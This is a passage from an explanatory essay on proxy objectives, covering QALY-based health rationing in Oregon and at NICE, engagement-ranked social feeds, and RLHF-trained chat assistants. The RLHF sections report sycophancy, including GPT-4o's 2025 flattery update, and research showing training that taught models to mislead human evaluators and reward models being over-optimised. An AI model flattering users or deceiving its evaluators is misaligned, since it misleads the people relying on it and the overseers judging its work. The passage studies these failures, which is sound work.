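The commission abandoned the formula and sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, which it ranked mainly by the values Oregonians had expressed at public hearings and community meetings. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery, such as surgery for appendicitis, came first, followed by maternity care. Infertility services were 15th, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by effectiveness and cost, then moved items by hand wherever the result still looked wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the estimates of net benefit had little effect on the final order.

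The new list had 709 pairs. (Baron and Ubel give that number for the first list, but the first list was much longer.) Oregon proposed to pay for everything down to line 587. The Office of Technology Assessment expected about 120,000 people to become eligible, and existing patients to gain some services and lose others (*OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal*, 1992).

Oregon needed federal permission, and in 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services denied it. Its lawyers thought the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the people who answered the survey might have been biased against disabled people. For example, someone who has never used a wheelchair may imagine that life in one is much worse than wheelchair users say it is.

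A related objection applies even if the weights are accurate. Suppose a drug gives ten more years of life to two patients, one in full health and one with a permanent disability weighted at 0.7. The drug produces 10 QALYs for the first patient and 7 for the second, so at a price of £210,000 it costs £21,000 per QALY for the first and £30,000 for the second. A payer with a limit of £25,000 per QALY would cover only the patient without the disability. A sum of QALYs therefore omits a value many people hold, that both patients have an equal claim to be kept alive.

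One could avoid this by giving the disability a weight of 1. But then a treatment that cured it would gain no QALYs, and disabled people who wanted the treatment would lose out. No weight solves both problems, because the belief that lives have equal value is separate from how good it is to be in a given state of health.

DiPrete and Coffman say the commissioners didn't believe their method was biased, but reluctantly removed the survey data to get the plan approved. The federal government held that they could consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners replaced the survey data with their own collective judgment, which reflected much of what the public had told them. If the survey answers were prejudiced, some of that prejudice may have carried over into the commissioners' judgment, where it would be harder to find. The government approved a revised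 plan in 1993.

Oregon rationed less care under the plan than supporters or opponents expected. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research by Oberlander and colleagues, who found that the state excluded very few services and saved only about 2 per cent. By 2007, though, the list had covered more than 1.5 million people at some point.

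In 2006 the commission adopted a new formula that included several factors the 1990 version had left out. It rated each condition on its effect on healthy years of life, the suffering it causes (including to relatives), its effects on other people, and whether it affects vulnerable groups. For some categories, the commission also rated how well early treatment prevents complications. It added the ratings, then multiplied the total by a weight for the category, the treatment's effectiveness, and how often patients need medical care.

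With invented ratings, an operation for a fatal condition might score 40 × (8 + 4) × 5 × 1 = 2,400, and a cap for a tooth 20 × (1 + 2) × 4 × 1 = 240. Cost only broke ties, so a minor treatment could not reach the top just by being cheap. But a treatment could rank just above another while costing a hundred times as much, and the formula would also leave out the other patients whom the extra money could have helped.

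### Limits on QALYs in the United States

US law now restricts the use of QALYs more tightly than it did when Oregon began ranking treatments. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a coverage threshold. Oregon's *SB 1508*, which took effect on 1 January 2025, prohibits the state's reviewers from relying on QALYs and similar measures when they rank treatments, and restricts their use of research that relies on them.

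Oregon's ban on using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) still lets the state consider whether patients feel better. *Changes to HERC statute* (Gingerich, 2024), a presentation by the director of the reviewing commission, distinguishes QALYs from the quality of life that patients report. A trial showing that a drug relieves pain can still count in the drug's favour, but the state can't use a general scale to compare that relief with an extra year of life.

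Oregon is also ending the ranked list. Under its 2022 federal agreement, the state has until 1 January 2027 to stop using a treatment's position on the list to deny coverage (Oregon Health Authority, 2026). After that, it must follow the ordinary Medicaid rules on what to cover. The change restricts ranking itself, since the list had not used cost per QALY for more than 30 years.

### NICE's severity weights

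England still uses the QALY but gives some QALYs more weight than others. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new medicines the National Health Service must pay for, has faced a problem similar to Oregon's. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* gives the example of local health managers in Stoke who refused a patient the breast cancer drug Herceptin in 2005, then gave way under public pressure. In 2009 NICE began to give extra weight to treatments that extend life for people close to death.

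Severity weights replaced that rule in 2022. Under its current manual, NICE (2022, updated March 2026) measures severity by how much future health patients lose under existing care, compared with people of the same age and sex. It calculates the loss both in QALYs and as a proportion, and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

| Weight per QALY | Proportion of future health lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
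| 1 | Less than 85% | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

The two measures give extra weight to different patients. An 80-year-old who loses 5.8 of 6 expected QALYs has lost 97 per cent and gets the highest weight. A young person can qualify by losing many years even if many remain. *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of a condition that starts at age 20, halves quality of life and brings death at 70 instead of 80. The patient expects 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35. NICE discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs. The weight is therefore only 1.2, not the top weight that a loss of 35 would seem to earn.

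Severity weights can favour someone with a slow, disabling illness who is in no immediate danger, while a person with appendicitis gets no extra weight if existing care already cures it. The weights seem to reflect concern for people who are badly off more than the urge to rescue people in immediate danger.

NICE normally considers a medicine good value if it costs no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Until April 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000, which the UK government says reflected patterns in earlier decisions and a compromise between affordability and access. NICE (2025) expected the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70. It also said the change was meant to improve conditions for drug companies, so the new range reflects industrial policy as well as what a year of health is worth to patients.

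The weights can turn a net loss of health into a net gain. Suppose a medicine costs £50,000 per QALY and treats a condition with a weight of 1.7. If the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, each QALY from the medicine displaces two others, a net loss of one. Counting the patient's QALY as 1.7 reduces the loss to 0.3. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, the weighted result is a gain of about 0.3. NICE accepts in its manual that it may recommend medicines that reduce the population's total health, because it sees a moral case for giving more to some patients.

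The patients who lose out are hard to identify. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports an early estimate from the drug industry's trade body. Judging the policy as a whole would also require knowing what other care the health service would have bought with the money.

In August 2026 NICE also adopted a new set of quality-of-life weights. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* predicts that, on average, the new weights will favor treatments that extend life over those that improve its quality. Suppose the weight for living with some illness rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An extra year with the illness then gains 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, while curing the illness for a year gains 0.4 instead of 0.5. The public's answers to a survey can therefore change which medicines patients get, even if the medicines work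 as well as before.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

Health systems can also go wrong when everyone agrees on the goal. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specialised nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people need more expensive care.

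Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified for automatic referral to the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

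Oregon's ranking left out a value people held, the duty to rescue. The hospitals already wanted to put the sickest patients first, but their algorithm used spending, which correlates with need, as a proxy for it. Asking the public what it cared about would not have revealed this fault, and neither would checking the algorithm's cost predictions, which were accurate for both Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with patients' diagnoses and test results. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

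## Feeds and chat assistants trained on user reactions

Social media companies and AI developers can't observe whether a post or an answer did someone any good, so they rely on what they can easily record, as the hospitals did when they used spending as a proxy for need. They have billions of records of what people clicked, shared, watched and rated, and they use them to train chat assistants and the systems that choose posts for people's feeds.

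### How a feed ranks posts

On Twitter, now called X, about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertising. A computer can't rank posts by that aim alone, so the company uses engagement, meaning reactions such as likes, replies and shares, which it can predict for each post.

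In the documentation for its published code, X describes how it ranks posts. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the platform. For each candidate, a model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and places posts with higher totals nearer the top. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the code, counts about 60 predictions per post and says the system narrows a few thousand candidates down to about 35.

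In August 2026, X published the weights it uses to rank posts. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. JOPR gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick gives a weight of −43.2 for marking a post "not interested". The table applies the like, reply and "not interested" weights to two posts, using invented probabilities for each reaction.

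| | Weight | Landscape photo from a followed account | Stranger's insult to the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 2% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Weighted sum | | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| After a 25% cut for strangers' posts | | 0.088 | 0.093 |

This user is six times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult still ranks higher because they might reply to it. The formula gives a delighted reply and a furious one the same weight.

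The weights also compensate for some actions being rare, so they don't show how much X values each action. The weight for reporting a post is −234, which led people to say that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR points out that the weight multiplies the chance that a given viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post already has.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms change their weights often. By December 2026, according to Mick, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. X had also started to label posts that push people to reply, so that predicted replies would add nothing to those posts' scores, although Mick couldn't confirm that this was switched on. People posting had presumably learned to fish for replies, the kind of response to a target that Goodhart's law describes.

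### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible defence of engagement ranking, that people react to what they want to see, on 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

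The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the chronological list, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.47 means very roughly that the average tweet from the algorithm was angrier than two-thirds of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
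| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to their preferences. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem.

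Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see out of roughly 20 collected. This list had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's list. If people also value hearing from those they disagree with, or living in a country where political opponents tolerate each other, ranking tweets by what they ask for may omit those values too.

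The third list could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with users' basic values rather than their opinions about single tweets. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. For each person, they compared orderings of the values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical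 and −1 if they are opposite. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted within those same posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication found a similar gap between the parties, but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

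Replies may be part of the reason. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, but the correlation was much weaker for posts they replied to, and slightly negative for Democrats. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the reactions, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. So if someone replies to a stranger to say they are wrong, the system may predict more replies of that kind and show the person more posts from similar strangers. The data on individual reactions came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

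Neither study measured whether the algorithm makes people's lives worse. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement but had no significant effect on their well-being or on how they felt about the two political parties. The irritation that Milli and colleagues recorded may therefore fade quickly, although seven weeks is short and a question about life satisfaction might miss a small harm.

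The algorithm moved people who switched to it towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction, partly because people kept following the activist accounts it had introduced them to. Many people would presumably want a say in whether a ranking formula changes their opinions in either direction, but neither an engagement score nor a happiness score records that wish.

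### Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a divided user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how engagement can mislead even a platform that only wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

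In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. Each item draws it in with probability *p*, in which case the user goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. While system 2 is still interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item. For every item, it gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. They call *p* the content's "moreishness" and treat system 2's wishes as what the user really wants.

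A visit has two parts. In the first, system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items. During the second part the user gains nothing and still pays *W* each time, so:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and doesn't visit the platform. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

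| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, meaning how strongly it tempts users to keep going, sessions are always longest at the point where the user's benefit falls to zero. If moreishness increases slightly beyond that point, the user quits altogether. This would baffle the platform's operators, because their most engaged users are the ones who suddenly delete their accounts.

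The platform could also lengthen sessions from 10 items to 13 by holding system 2's interest for longer. The user's benefit would then rise from 5 to 6.5 instead of falling to 2. The session data are the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from session length whether it has helped the user.

Moreishness isn't always bad either. Suppose value rises somewhat with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. The user is then best off at *p* = 0.5, with a benefit of 6. But a platform that maximised session length would push *p* to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 items and the benefit is zero again. The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model followed the same pattern.

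The model includes no advertising, so the harm comes entirely from taking people's behaviour to show what they want. But it assumes that users accurately predict before each visit how much they will benefit. Someone who opens an app out of habit, without making that prediction, could keep visiting even though the visits make them worse off.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A platform can give more weight to reactions that take more thought. Facebook tried something like this in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that talking to people online was better for well-being than passively reading or watching. He also expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, so the company at least presented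 the change as giving up some engagement to improve users' well-being.

In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to describe Facebook's formula for ranking posts. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment five, and a substantial comment 30, with more points for interactions between people who were close to each other. This was probably a better proxy for friendship than watch time, but it left out what people were saying to one another, so a bitter argument between cousins about immigration could earn as many points as a conversation about planning a wedding.

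In the leaked documents, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Some European political parties had told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. The documents also suggest a more self-interested motive for the change, since comments and reshares had been falling in 2017. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes a former Facebook data scientist who noted that the formula Twitter published in 2023 favoured replies in a very similar way to Facebook's.

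Facebook kept adjusting the weights, and in September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, according to Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active as before, so some of the anger in the feed had apparently not benefited even Facebook.

A recommender could also predict how content will make people feel. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) collected emotional responses to about 61,000 short videos, and pleasantness rankings of nearly 27,000, so that recommenders could use something other than watch time. Its models predicted the responses surprisingly well. But a feed that ranked videos purely by pleasantness would optimize only for pleasure, and would hide a documentary about a war from someone who wanted to understand it.

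### Training a chat assistant from comparisons

A chat assistant begins as a language model that predicts the next piece of text, which doesn't by itself make it helpful. To change this, developers show people a request with two possible answers and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score *r* that predicts how people would rate it. In the usual formula:

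probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. With a gap of three points, it predicts 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. (People often disagree about which answer is better, and the single score averages over that.)

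Developers then train the assistant on new requests. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike the answers people compared.

The whole process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It lets developers train for qualities that they can't define, such as tact. But a rater usually has a few minutes to judge an answer and doesn't see what happens afterwards. If an answer gives bad medical advice in a confident tone, the rater may well prefer it.

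Raters also like to be agreed with. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or balance. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) summarises two studies of its causes. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from several major developers, and found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written agreement to a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically that training makes an assistant more sycophantic if answers that endorse the user's belief earn more reward on average.

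A small preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained assistant. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, the original model agrees with it half the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every disagreeing one. Raters with preferences matching those scores would choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. The best policy under the penalised reward multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The assistant then agrees 73 per cent of the time if β is 0.5, and 99 per cent if β is 0.1.

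### Gao and colleagues' curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training optimises too hard against a reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

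The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. For the simplest method, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. For this method it is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β, which earlier stood for the penalty, now sets how quickly optimisation starts to do harm. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

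| Answers generated | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of ten answers gave 83 per cent of the possible gain, and choosing from 60,000 gave less. With reinforcement learning, the gain also rose and then fell, though the curve had a slightly different shape. The gain peaked higher with larger proxies trained on more comparisons. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model helped no more than stopping early would have.

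The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment has the same weakness as the simulations with two reward functions. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact numbers. Later work has found similar curves in other settings, including newer methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024). Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models so that their errors might cancel out. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models often made the same errors.

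In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave real people a few minutes to decide whether an assistant's answers were correct. Evaluators in that position reward any answer they can't tell apart from a correct one. Training on human feedback made the assistant no better at the tasks, but better at convincing people. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

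### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything. They posted examples of it admiring a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick and supporting someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

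*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of people's feedback and of the assistant's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

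Adding a useful signal, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an honest criticism of a bad business plan scores 8 on the main signal but 4 on the thumbs signal, because people don't enjoy it, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal gets 30 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9, so training favours flattery even though the main signal still favours honesty. The same happens at any weight above about 29 per cent.

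Before its release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of those the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. But this trial relied on users' reactions, as did the new reward signal, so a flattering model would be expected to pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation results and users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

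On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy in future, and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even if other measurements looked good. Users' complaints had supplied information that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lacked. But the flattery was unusually blatant, and people might not notice an assistant that was only a little too agreeable.

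### Sycophancy and well-being since the withdrawal

Developers now measure sycophancy directly. OpenAI designed its own sycophancy test and reported the results in the system card for GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. It found that 14.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, compared with 5.2 per cent for the main version of GPT-5.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tried to measure whether an assistant changes its mind because of new evidence or a new argument, or because the user insists. In a small test with questions about contested values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for doing so. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants. An assistant that adapts to each user can also look balanced on average. If it agrees with conservatives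 in some conversations and progressives in others, its answers as a whole cover both views, but no user hears a disagreement.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, assistants endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated that advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use the assistant again. Training on those ratings would therefore produce more of the advice that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

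In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion.

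It is harder to establish whether chat assistants make people's lives better or worse overall. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages. Heavier users tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the assistant and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Averages can also hide rare harms. If one person in a thousand becomes convinced of something dangerous while the rest get useful help with their work, a survey might well show an improvement in average well-being.

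### Users who like being agreed with

Many people prefer the outputs that these studies criticise. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some described GPT-4o as a friend and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. For those users, this may have been like losing a particular possession, which a better replacement doesn't fully make up for.

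Someone who overrides people's reactions needs another standard, and it may be worse. For example, an engineer who disapproves of celebrity gossip could decide that nobody really wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people's deliberate (system 2) preferences are the right ones to satisfy, which is also debatable. A person might plan to watch two videos, watch six, and rightly think afterwards that it was a lovely evening. Even asking people what they want has drawbacks, as the tweets about the other side showed.

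Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, accept that paternalism is a danger but think approval is the wrong target. They argue that people say they want accurate and honest assistants but reward agreement in the moment. They would instead judge advice by its results, such as whether a business plan succeeds, and let the user's own goal determine which results count. They acknowledge that a system trained only on results could learn to lie to people for their own good, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that more patients take it. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images", because one deceives people to win approval and the other to improve outcomes. They would therefore require the assistant to be honest, however much approval or benefit a lie would bring.

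An honest assistant can still be warm, so honesty and high user ratings only partly conflict. If someone shares a first novel and wants encouragement, the assistant can tell them what works in it. But if they ask whether to remortgage their house to publish it, they are asking for a judgement, and they will probably give a lower rating to the answer they need. Respecting their wishes means answering that question, even if they press thumbs-down afterwards.

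## Whether plural values can be put into one score

The obvious way to repair an objective that leaves out a value is to add the value and give it a weight. Oregon did this in 2006, when it added suffering and effects on other people to its formula for ranking treatments. The planners who assessed the Orme Dam did it too, adding a row to their table for harm to the Yavapai. Cross and colleagues showed that even a complete list of values is dangerous if the weights are bad enough. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain values have no right weights. If they are right, a designer who had listed everything people care about would still have no correct score to give a machine.

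### One value or several

Hedonists are usually *monists*. They think friendship, knowledge and everything else worth having is good only because it brings pleasure, so a perfect measure of pleasure would leave nothing out. *Value pluralism* is the view that several things are good in their own right and do not reduce to one. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, argued that goods such as liberty and equality can be genuine and still conflict, and that no common measure ranks them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to AI. If Berlin is right, more data about people will not reveal the correct weights for combining these goods into one score, because no such weights exist.

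One argument for pluralism is based on regret. Suppose you miss a friend's birthday party to finish a good book. Many people would be sorry about the party even if they were sure they had chosen well. But if the book and the party were good only as sources of pleasure, and the book gave more, they would have no more to regret than someone who took a £20 note instead of a £10 note.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) attributes this argument from regret to Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, and reports Thomas Hurka's reply that a monist who gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can still regret that the second person got nothing. This explains why someone who cares about the second person might feel bad. It doesn't show that anything of moral value was lost, because on the monist's view it doesn't matter who has the pleasure.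 Pluralism seems closer to how such choices feel, but that doesn't prove that pluralism is true.

Even if pluralism is true, it may be possible to rank options. Values are *incommensurable* if they share no common unit of measurement. Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Dorst thinks this is often true of a mug and a sum of money. (Philosophers also use both words in other ways, and some use them interchangeably.) Nobody has a unit for both the beauty of a cathedral and the safety of its visitors, but if the roof is about to fall in, closing the building is plainly better than leaving it open.

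### Raz on friendship and money

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. The same seems true of friendship, since someone who valued a friendship at £40,000 and would drop it for £41,000 would hardly be a friend.

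Raz thought that people who gave up companionship for money were choosing a different kind of life, which might be a good one but would have no room for companionship. He did not think companionship was worth more than money, since that would mean these people were making a mistake. A designer who gave friendship an enormous weight would therefore have misunderstood him, because the weight would still put a price on friendship, even if that price were £10 million.

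Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions, such as marriage, a person takes part in. The argument also concerns what a friend has to believe, which limits what it shows about scores. Friends do miss dinners to work overtime, and an observer who saw enough of these choices might be able to fit a formula to them, even if the friends would be appalled by it.

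### The small-improvement argument

Another argument, for which Raz also gave an example, aims to show that no such formula could fit. Suppose a young woman could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better to her. If one number could rank all her options, better options would have higher numbers and equally good options would have the same number. It would follow that:

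1. Since neither career is better, both must have the same score, say 70.
2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year is slightly better than the original legal career, so it must score more than 70, say 70.1.
3. The better-paid legal career therefore scores more than the musical career, so it must be better than the musical career.

But she still doesn't think the career with the extra £500 is better than the other. If she is right, the two original careers were not equally good, and no pair of numbers describes how good they are. Chang named this the *small improvement argument*. In 1958, R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

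One reply is that she doesn't know enough, because one career may be better for her by a margin too small for her to detect. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, answers with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have been hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be.

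John Broome and others attribute the difficulty of some comparisons, such as between two careers, to vagueness. The word "bald" has borderline cases that counting a man's hairs doesn't settle, and "better" may be vague in the same way. One career would then be better, or the two would be equal, but it would be indeterminate which.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but she thinks they can still be compared. In her view they are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says the usual three relations may be enough for lengths and weights but not for values.

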